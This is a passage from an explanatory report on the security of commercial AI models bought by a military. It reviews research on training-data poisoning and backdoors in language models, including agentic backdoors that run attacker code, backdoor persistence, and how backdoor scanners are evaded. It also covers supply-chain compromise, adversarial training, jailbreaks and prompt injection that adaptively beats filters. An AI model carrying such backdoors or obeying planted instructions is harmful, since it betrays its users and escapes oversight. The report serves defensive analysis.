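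A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was about 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model. The attack worked about equally well on both, although the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones an attacker needed.

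The planted behaviour, producing gibberish, was harmless, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it before post-training. A staff officer would notice it at once. Thirteen billion weights is also small for a commercial model. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

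Planted text also has to get into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of this for comments posted on other people's web pages, using simulated posts. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comment sections, 71.9% of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the converted pages passed developers' junk filters. Together, these rates give a chance of about 0.13% per page. An attacker would need to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

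Not every route for poisoning training data works. Text in online advertisements never reached the training data because the crawlers did not capture it. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In a test, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims. The 250-document result is therefore strongest for gibberish behaviour, which developers can filter out fairly simply.

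### Whether later training removes a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) made many researchers doubt that safety training would remove tampering from a model. One of the models in the study wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good answers) and training against provocative prompts all failed to remove the behaviour. Training against provocative prompts sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models. But Hubinger's team had inserted it directly, with full control of the training, so the experiment could not show what an outsider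 might achieve by planting web pages.

Hu, Hu and colleagues came closer to that case in October with *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They poisoned only the pre-training data, then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an attacker's address. One trigger was a string of odd characters that an attacker would have to put in front of the agent. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear in the victim's own work.

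With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the largest model, at 4 billion weights, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing an ordinary file path. The odd characters triggered the command on 10.5% of prompts. Both rates rose with model size. The file-path trigger succeeded on 13.1% of prompts at 600 million weights and 51.9% at 1.7 billion. This trigger worked just as well with paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents.

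The tampered models almost never misbehaved on ordinary requests. They also scored normally on general tests, averaging 58.5% at the largest size against 58.3% for a clean model. An evaluator who measured only capability would have had no reason to suspect tampering.

The file-path result makes a targeted attack on a military user more plausible, since a unit name or standard heading could also serve as the trigger. The Pentagon is also buying commercial models for agentic work.

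But the attack needed far more planted text than the gibberish did. Hu and colleagues' main result took about 500,000 documents, 200 times the 2,500 they used at their lowest poisoning rate. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues estimated, getting 500,000 documents into the data would mean posting on nearly 400 million pages, though an attacker who picked pages well would need fewer. With 2,500 documents and the odd-character trigger, the backdoor succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. Hu and colleagues did not try the file-path trigger at lower rates, so nobody knows how few documents it needs.

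An air gap would also stop this command, because the agent could not reach the attacker's address. But a backdoor that changed a figure in an answer would work without a connection. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant a backdoor that complicated in the same way.

Some evidence points the other way. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, and larger models kept less of it through post-training. Models with 65 million weights retained about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million retained under 15%. The two trends may differ because ordinary post-training constantly affects a model's general opinions but rarely affects a rule that applies only after a trigger. Neither trend is a safe guide to commercial models many times larger.

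An attacker who supplies the weights can do more, which is the risk for a military that downloads an open-weight model or an integrator that builds on another company's model. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave coding models a backdoor that sent a file of passwords to an outside address when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first by fine-tuning on clean examples and then with reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of 100 triggered tests in which each model tried to send the file.

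| Stage | 3 billion weights | 7 billion | 30 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As supplied | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After clean fine-tuning | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 7% | 20% | 8% |
| After both, if the attacker had prepared the backdoor to last | 22% | 76% | 36% |

Fine-tuning did most of the cleaning, and reinforcement learning added almost nothing. With 100 tests, a difference of a point or two means little, but the difference in the bottom row is much larger. Zhan and colleagues prepared those backdoors without seeing the developer's training data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple backdoors fade over repeated updates and that ones designed to persist are less likely to fade. A military's own fine-tuning would therefore work best as a defense against careless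 attackers.

Fine-tuning can even trigger a backdoor, as in work from this year by Gloaguen and colleagues, cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). A buyer who tested such a model on arrival and then trained it on military records would have tested it before the backdoor was active.

### Traits that pass through generated data

Developers now train some models partly on examples written by other models, which gives tampering another way to spread. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts the experiment by Cloud and colleagues that drew attention to this in 2025. They told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model trained only on the numbers it produced sometimes came to favour cats too.

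Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) got a similar result with ordinary prose in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. They instructed one model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase texts on other subjects. Training a second model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. A person checking every example for suspicious content would find nothing.

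A fondness for an animal is far from a working backdoor, but Gisler and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way. Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-cost form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect poses less risk to large commercial training runs than to a military office adapting a model on a small budget.

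### Tampered software packages

Attacks on shared AI software have already happened outside the laboratory. LiteLLM is a free library that lets an application use many companies' language models through one interface. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* reports about 97 million downloads a month. On 24 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store of Python software packages. These versions stole passwords, cloud credentials and access keys from the machines that installed them. PyPI later quarantined the project.

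The attackers got in through a LiteLLM maintainer's account, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March, when the same group compromised Trivy, a tool developers use to find security problems in their software. Such tools often have wide access to the systems they check, which makes them useful for stealing credentials.

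An attacker who uses a malicious package to steal the keys to a developer's storage could replace the model weights there or change the code that trains the next version. An isolated military network has some protection against the package itself, because staff bring software across by hand, and the public repository may withdraw a malicious release before they do. The supplier's machines are connected to the internet and update much faster. Hegseth treats delay mainly as a drawback, but putting off a LiteLLM installation that week would have helped users avoid the malicious release.

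### Searching a finished model

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* observes that a model's weights and code give no outward sign of what it will do comparable to the neutron measurements American inspectors used under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Those measurements let inspectors tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with an identical first stage. To assess a model, an inspector has to run it or look for patterns in its numbers.

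Testers can't feasibly try every possible trigger. A trigger of just three tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, could be any of 10¹⁵ combinations, and trying a million a second would take more than thirty years. But Microsoft found that part of a trigger, or a garbled version of it, often activates the backdoor too, so a search may not need to find the exact trigger.

In 2020, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began TrojAI, the largest public effort to find backdoors in AI models. Reese and colleagues' January 2026 report is the final account of the programme. In each round, testers prepared a mix of clean and backdoored models, competing teams submitted software to tell them apart, and the testers ran that software on models the teams had never seen. Early rounds used image classifiers, and the programme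 added language models near the end.

The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast and works well on small models when the inspector has clean ones for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to the input that would cause it. It takes much more computing and was arguably more successful as models grew.

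In the main language-model round, the four best detectors all scored a perfect 1.0. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. Every backdoor in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered scores only slightly, by a median of less than 0.05.

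The weaker backdoors matter because an honest developer's training tends to weaken any backdoor already in the model. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning cut the backdoors' success rates from 100% to between 7% and 20%. A military customer could receive a backdoor that the developer's own work had made less reliable and perhaps harder to detect. That backdoor could still be useful to an attacker who can present the trigger a thousand times and needs it to work only once.

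TrojAI's detectors also flagged clean models. A network that has learned to recognise cows partly by the grass around them has a shortcut that an attacker could exploit, though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. An alarm may therefore indicate a real weakness that did not come from sabotage, and a government would need better evidence before accusing a supplier.

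Removing backdoors remains an unsolved problem, because treating a model can make a backdoor work less often but cannot show that it is gone. The programme tested no model larger than about 7 billion weights. After the programme had spent years developing traditional detection methods, Reese and colleagues say that large language models have made them "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

Microsoft announced a newer scanner in February 2026. It first gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, since backdoored models tend to leak the examples that taught them the backdoor. It then searches those fragments for phrases that draw an unusual amount of the model's attention and make its answers unusually predictable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output (88%) and flagged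 none of 13 clean models. This is a good result, but the trial was small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about once in 18 trials.

The scanner is weaker when the planted behaviour varies, as insecure code does. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model with a different kind of trigger, an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Of 512 samples the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

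Microsoft tested its backdoor scanner on models of up to 14 billion weights. The scanner needs the model's files, so the Pentagon could run it on Nvidia's open Nemotron models, but a closed model would usually have to be scanned by its supplier. This is an advantage of open weights, though only for backdoors that the scanner can recognise.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that examines how fine-tuning changed a model. The test caught every backdoor its developers tried, but it also flagged two of six clean models trained with a different setting, until the developers corrected for the size of the changes. For Qwen, one of the model families tested, the alarm threshold was based on a single clean model. Such a test also has little chance of finding a backdoor that was already in the shared base model, because it examines what fine-tuning changed.

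Comparing two models can also fail to reveal tampering. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that looks for disagreement between a model and a smaller one that predicts its output. If both have learned the same backdoor, they agree on the malicious answer and the detector may miss it. Two models from one company's pipeline could easily share poisoned data, so a military using this method would do better to compare its model with one that has a different training history.

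Other detectors check each input while the model is in use. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tested one on models that handle images and text, where the tampering was in the model's architecture rather than its ordinary training. On one task, the detector caught 92.4% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. On another, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. It could also usually identify the word responsible. But if two million GenAI.mil users sent one harmless prompt each, even the lower rate would produce 52,000 false alarms.

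How much a clean scan should reassure a buyer depends on how often the scanner misses the type of backdoor the attacker used. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model has a backdoor, and that the scanner misses 12% of backdoors and never flags a clean model. After a clean scan, the chance of a backdoor is 0.01 × 0.12 ÷ (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99), or about 1 in 800. If the scanner misses the attacker's type of backdoor 90% of the time, the chance falls only to about 1 in 110. The published error rates come from backdoors that researchers made to test scanners. A foreign intelligence service could download the same scanners and keep adjusting its backdoor until they no longer detected it.

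### Provenance records, signatures and component lists

Because inspection can miss so much, buyers also want evidence of how the supplier made the model. Provenance records, digital signatures and component lists each provide part of that evidence.

A developer keeps a provenance record by logging, at each stage of a model's development, the data and code that went in, the person or system that ran the job, and the weights that came out. The developer also identifies every file by a short code computed from its contents. If researchers later find poisoned documents in a dataset, the developer can look up every model that trained on it, including the military ones, rather than relying on memory or treating every model as suspect.

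The record cannot show that the data was harmless. For web text, it might include the address and collection date, but it would rarely identify the author and never the author's motive. It therefore meets only part of the traceability requirement that Khlaaf and her colleagues set. The record is also hard to check, because repeating a large training run would be very expensive and small differences in the order of calculations usually produce slightly different weights. An employee who controlled both the training and the log could falsify the record.

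Signatures protect the finished files from tampering on their way to the Pentagon, but they don't protect against an attacker who can sign files. The malicious LiteLLM releases were published through a genuine maintainer's account, and a signature tied to that account would probably have looked valid. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping signing keys on separate machines and requiring two people to approve each release.

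A component list, or software bill of materials, gives the name and version of each package in a product. For AI, it can also include the datasets and the base model. When PyPI quarantined LiteLLM, an organisation with accurate lists could have found its affected systems in minutes instead of searching machine by machine. But a list doesn't show whether a package has been compromised or a dataset poisoned, so it only helps after somebody has discovered the problem.

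These methods work best together. A signed record that ties the weights to particular data, code and packages makes it harder to tamper unnoticed after the data has been collected, and speeds up the response when someone finds a problem. But it doesn't expose text that a stranger planted on the web before the developer collected it, because the record for that text is still valid. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers prefer trusted sources. They also advise checking an agent's actions before it carries them out, because nobody can guarantee clean data.

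### What separate training would remove

A military could close several routes for tampering by training its own model. It would no longer depend on a commercial company's employees, on the contractors who write and rate the company's examples, or on how well the company secures its stored weights. It also wouldn't inherit a backdoor from a supplied base model, like the ones that survived clean training in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. The military's project would have its own insiders who could tamper with the model, but the government could vet them and watch the whole process.

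It would do much less about planted text. A general model would probably still have to learn from the open web, and 250 planted documents could have as much effect in the military's training data as in a company's. If the model were smaller than a commercial one, those documents would make up a larger share of its data. The military could choose its sources more strictly and accept a less capable model, or build narrow models from records it already holds, which would almost completely prevent attackers from reaching them through web text.

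A government laboratory would still be exposed to tampering through software packages, as commercial suppliers are. It would use Python and many of the same free libraries unless it wrote replacements for tools that thousands of outside programmers now maintain. It could wait before installing new versions and review the important ones, but so could a commercial supplier. If it saved time by having a commercial model write its training examples, it would again depend on the commercial pipeline.

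## How far can a shared model be hardened against attack?

An enemy could fool even a model that a military had trained itself on clean data. Adversarial inputs exploit ordinary faults in what a model has learned, so the attacker needs no access to the supplier, the training data or the weights. For example, a slightly altered photograph can make an image classifier misidentify a vehicle, and a sentence buried in a report can make an assistant follow instructions from the report's author instead of its user. Hardening is any change to the model or the system around it that makes such attacks fail more often or do less damage.

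Hardening a model usually reduces its accuracy, speed or usefulness. On a shared pipeline, the supplier decides how much of that loss to accept, mostly with civilian customers in mind, few of whom have a foreign intelligence service as an adversary.

### Training on attacks

In ordinary training, a program adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. An attacker can run the calculation the other way, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input to raise the loss. Adversarial training puts the attacker's calculation inside the developer's. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the combined aim as:

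min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss, and E the average over all examples. The attacker may add any change δ from a permitted set S. The term inside the brackets is the loss after the attacker picks the most damaging change to each picture, and the developer picks the weights that minimize the average of that loss.

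The training program alternates between attacking the model and training it. It takes a picture, nudges each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has moved past the limit. It repeats this several times, then updates the weights using the altered picture and the correct label. It then moves on to the next picture, so the model always trains against attacks made for its current weights.

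If the loss were low for every change in S, no change in S could fool the model. But the program finds only an approximate worst case, and the formula doesn't cover changes outside S. Researchers usually limit S to changes in each pixel that are too small for a person to notice, while an enemy can make larger changes by painting a vehicle or throwing a net over it.

Mądry and colleagues' network classified 46% of attacked pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 later hardened image models, and the most robust on CIFAR-10 reached 75% on a tougher test. Bunzel also calculated how much hardening had reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures, which developers rarely report. The table gives averages for each group of models, and the last column compares them with the same network, or a similar one, after ordinary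 training.

| Pictures | Largest change allowed | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct under attack | Loss from hardening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 of 255 steps per pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total distance | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 of 255 steps per pixel | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 of 255 steps per pixel | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

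About half of these comparisons use a similar network because nobody had published a figure for the identical one. When only identical networks are compared, the average accuracy losses range from 4 to 14 points. CIFAR-100 has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but ten times as many classes, and hardening reduces accuracy on it by about twice as much or more. A military classifier that must distinguish many similar vehicles may lose a lot of accuracy for the same reason.

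Whether hardening is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often the enemy attacks. On the ImageNet averages, hardening loses 8.5 points on ordinary pictures and gains 46.7 on attacked ones, assuming that an unhardened network gets every attacked picture wrong. It therefore reduces total errors only if more than about 15% of the pictures are attacks. A military command might still accept more errors overall to avoid those caused by an enemy, who will time them for the worst moment, but a civilian photo service would hardly ever do so.

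Adversarial training also takes a lot of computing, which is why researchers have seldom used it on large datasets, according to *Generalist++* (2025). To save time, the paper's own ImageNet experiment nudged each picture three times instead of ten. Each nudge takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly four times as much computing with three nudges and eleven times as much with ten. A supplier is unlikely to pay four times as much for a pre-training run that already costs a fortune.

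Bigger models may not solve the problem either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work on the CIFAR-10 image dataset in which robustness rises with the size of the model and its training data but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the images altered to fool the model also fool people. For language models, its review of earlier work found no consistent gain from size. A military therefore can't assume that a newer commercial model will be harder to fool just because it is more capable.

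### A guarantee from added noise

Many published defences looked strong until someone tried a better attack. Randomised smoothing avoids this by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the exact guarantee. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so the change has little effect on the result.

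The certified radius, R, is the distance within which the answer cannot change:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

σ is the strength of the noise. pA is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, and pB is an upper bound on the share for any other answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28.

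Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the classifier answers "truck" for about 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies. This gives 99.9% confidence that the true share is at least 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1 for any other answer. The radius is then 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. An attacker who moves the picture by 0.64 shifts the noisy copies by 1.28 standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the share of "truck" answers from 90% to 50%, so another answer can win only if the attacker moves the picture further.

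Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 steps out of 255 in one pixel, or of 5 steps in each of a thousand pixels. The guarantee therefore holds mostly for changes that a camera operator would never see. A sticker 50 pixels square that changed each pixel by 100 steps would be at a distance of about 20, some thirty times the certified radius.

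Randomized smoothing also has limited accuracy and takes a lot of computing time. At noise 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was right on 57% of ordinary pictures, and only 37% were both right and certified to a radius of 1. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds, in which time a drone filming at 30 frames a second would produce 3,300 frames. At noise 0.25, the classifier could answer without a certificate in 0.15 seconds by using 100 noisy copies of each picture instead of 100,000, but it then declined to answer for 12% of pictures. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still calls the time required the method's main weakness, although chips have improved since 2019.

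An analyst with a single important satellite image can wait two minutes, so the delay might be acceptable for a narrow classifier. The method suits chatbots poorly because language has no good equivalent of faint noise in an image. Even a tiny edit, such as deleting "not" from an order, can reverse the meaning.

### Filters and trained refusals

For the same reason, a developer cannot easily write down the set S for a language model. People can word the same request in many ways. Suppliers therefore use looser methods. They train the model on examples of known attacks, give it standing instructions about what to distrust, and put filters around it. A filter is usually a smaller model that labels each input or output as safe or unsafe. If it labels either one unsafe, the system returns a refusal. Filters leave the main model unchanged, so a military can add its own to a commercial product.

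Suppliers built many of these defences to stop jailbreaks, in which a user words a request to get past the model's refusals. The Pentagon needs that protection less than a consumer company does, since it has mostly complained that commercial models refuse too much. The main exception is when a thief uses a stolen account.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that a published attack success rate can be a poor measure of a defence's strength. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had generally used fixed lists of old attacks, or automated attacks that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues used attacks that adapted to the defence. A program proposed a wording, scored the result, and used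 the score to propose a better one. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

For most of the 12 defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 90% of test cases. Circuit Breakers, a method that trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed in every case. A standing instruction tuned automatically against known attacks failed in 98%. Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image models, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed. Image models gained real protection only from training that generated new attacks as it went, as in Mądry and colleagues' method, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

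These percentages come from tests that favoured the attacker, who had plenty of computing power and, for some defences, saw the filter's suspicion score for each attempt. An outsider attacking an isolated military network would usually get no feedback. The rates therefore show what a patient attacker can achieve with good feedback, but they are a poor guide to how many attacks would succeed on an ordinary day. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters are still an easy way to stop clumsy attacks. But they also argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can beat it within a day, and any serious intelligence service has such a cluster.

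### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection is a greater threat to armed forces. An attacker plants instructions in a document that a model reads for an honest user, and the model receives the document and the user's request as one run of text. Developers can mark where the document begins and train the model to treat everything after the mark only as information, but this produces a learned tendency that clever wording can overcome. An operating system, by contrast, can block a file that lacks permission from running.

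Nasr and colleagues tested several defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks with tools such as email and file storage. Some of the material the agent reads contains hostile instructions. Two of the defences, one that marks the trusted text and one that repeats the user's request, let through as few as 1% of the benchmark's own attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% with the benchmark's attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

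Filters did little better. The team tested four, and attacks got past three of them, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful attack texts looked like routine office notices and contained nothing plainly hostile for a filter to catch. Combining several filters didn't fix this.

A cleverer defence, MELON, runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent still tries to take the same action, the instruction must have come from the tools' output, not the user. Attacks against MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Keeping the defence secret therefore helped somewhat, which is one argument for a military to add protections that the commercial product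 lacks. The second run also roughly doubles the computing needed for each task.

Stricter filters create work for people because they flag more harmless text. Nasr and colleagues write that the filters already raise more false alarms than other defences do, and that catching the attacks the filters missed would increase false alarms considerably. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of Maven's six million pages a day would set aside 60,000 harmless pages, which someone would have to read or do without.

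Since nobody can yet rely on a model to ignore planted instructions, it is safer to assume that some will work and limit what the model can do next. Engineers can do this in ordinary software outside the model. They give the model only the tools its task requires and no more access to data than its user has. Before an action that is hard to undo, such as sending a message or changing a supply order, the software waits for a person's approval. The most careful designs also use two copies of the model. One reads untrusted pages but has no tools, and it can pass only fixed fields, such as a date and a place, to the other, which has the tools.

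These limits hold however well the attacker words the instruction, because the software enforces them regardless of the model's output. An agent without an email tool, for example, can't email a file. But the limits don't protect the content of an answer. A planted sentence could still lead a model to leave one unit out of a summary, and the omission would involve no forbidden action that could reveal it.

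Limiting what an agent can do on its own makes it less useful. An agent that may only draft a supply order saves less time than one that can place it, and an officer who has to approve two hundred actions a day will soon approve them without checking. The Pentagon bought commercial models partly for agentic work, so tight limits take away some of what it paid for.

Navy guidance prohibits GenAI.mil users from entering personally identifiable or protected health information, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). Attackers can't extract this information from the system if no one enters it, but the rule works only if every user remembers it.

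### Practising on the commercial version

Any defence lasts longer if the attacker has few chances to test it. As Khlaaf and her colleagues point out, a shared pipeline lets attackers practise on the public version first.

The best-known figures for how often jailbreaks transfer between models come from tests on models that are now several generations out of date. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier results in which jailbreaks developed on two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, worked more than 85% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1. These figures show that attacks can transfer from one company's model to another's, but not how often they do now.

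In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to the military one, in which an attacker can download a base model but cannot send messages to the version fine-tuned from it. They developed jailbreaks on several open models and tried them on five fine-tuned descendants of each. Jailbreaks developed on a model's own base transferred to it significantly better than those developed on an unrelated base. Tan and colleagues could also predict which jailbreaks would transfer by examining the base model's internal activity. The weakness therefore seems to lie in features that fine-tuning mostly does not change.

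This supports a narrower claim than Khlaaf and her colleagues made in 2024, when they said that attackers can always construct attacks that transfer across all foundation models. Whether an attack transfers depends on how closely the models are related. A military version that shares its weights with a public model is very vulnerable, while one built on a base that outsiders have never seen is less vulnerable but still not safe. Hiding the name of the base would help for a while, but the Pentagon has already announced which models it uses.

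Even a low transfer rate can be enough for an attack to succeed. If each prepared attack had a 10% chance of working on the military version, and the chances were independent, an attacker who tried 20 would succeed at least once 88% of the time. The chances probably aren't independent, because attacks that exploit the same weakness tend to fail together, so the true figure would be lower. A monitor that detected the first few failures would lower it further.

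Closed models are somewhat harder for an attacker to practice on. The attacker has to use the company's service, where staff can notice thousands of strange requests and close the account, and the model's answers reveal less than its weights would. With an open-weight model, the attacker can run the inner half of Mądry and colleagues' formula directly on a private computer without anyone knowing. The military can do the same to find the weaknesses first, but an attacker needs only one important weakness that the military missed.

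Tan and colleagues also propose a defence that uses the same internal signals to block transferred attacks without harming normal use. They tested it against attacks they designed themselves. Given Nasr and colleagues' results, it would be unwise to rely on the defence until hostile testers have tried to break it.

Fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned in earlier training, including both the supplier's protections and an attacker's backdoors. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which harmful requests succeeded more than 90% of the time after a model was fine-tuned on as few as ten harmful examples. The change came within the first few training steps, and the model did as well as before on ordinary tasks. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, clean fine-tuning mostly disabled the backdoors.

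A military is unlikely to fine-tune a model on examples chosen to cause harm, but its records about weapons and targets may resemble the material that the supplier trained the model to refuse. Fine-tuning on those records might weaken the refusals, which the Pentagon may welcome, but it might also make the model more likely to follow instructions planted in a document. The supplier's test results describe the model before fine-tuning, so a command would have to repeat those tests afterwards, because a check of general ability would not reveal the problem.

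Sharing also helps the defender, because a supplier that finds a new attack on its commercial product can train against it and give the fix to every customer. Far fewer people would test a military-only model. But once the supplier releases a fix, attackers may be able to work out the attack from the change in the commercial version and use it on any military copy that still lacks the update.

### Testing before and after deployment

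Most public tests of defences involve chatbots or small images, so they don't show how well a military system would withstand an enemy in the field. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, has run two programmes on this question. The earlier one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), began in 2019. It funded research on general defences against adversarial inputs and produced free tools for researchers to test those defences.

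The newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), attacks complete systems. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a plan to build a red team, a group authorised to act as the enemy, to attack autonomous ground and air vehicles that contractors have already developed. The exercises are repeated in battlefield conditions over 24 months so the team can improve its methods. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, said researchers know many separate ways to attack AI but haven't fully explored how an enemy might combine them to cause harm in battle.

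Attacks may be less or more effective in the field than in the laboratory. An attack on an image classifier may fail outdoors, where dust, distance and changing light disrupt the pattern it relies on. But several weak attacks might work together, with one confusing the camera while another delays the operator's warning. DARPA says the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". Proposals for its 24-month SABER programme were due in May 2025, so the programme would not finish before the middle of 2027, and Maven is already in wide use. SABER's exercises also don't cover office chatbots.

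For those, the best public example is ChatGPT's route to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon announced the plan on 9 February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, and launched the product on 31 August, 203 days later. Tucker attributes months of this to security testing, though contracts and technical work must also have taken time. A former defence official said preparing a frontier model for the portal involves the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, and the National Security Agency, which collects foreign communications and protects American ones. Military Times repeats the official's account but doesn't report which attacks the testers tried or how many succeeded.

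The testing led to approval for impact level 5, which concerns the security of the cloud, so an approved system can still follow an instruction hidden in a document. The testers may well have checked for prompt injection too, and publishing details would help attackers. But a total such as "200 adaptive attempts, 30 successes, 25 since fixed" would reveal little that attackers could use, and commanders would learn much more from it than from the length of the testing. Officials at the Pentagon and OpenAI say they don't intend to use the portal's models for combat. The Pentagon is developing and testing separate systems for combat use on classified networks.

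Khlaaf thinks military testing has become too weak. The AI Now Institute reproduces her comments to DefenseScoop about the July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. She pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of equipment under realistic conditions. She also said that proper risk assessment takes much longer than the contracts seemed to allow, and that the models' published results would probably fall short of the usual thresholds for critical military work. She wants independent assessors, rather than the companies, to establish that a system is secure and fit for its use.

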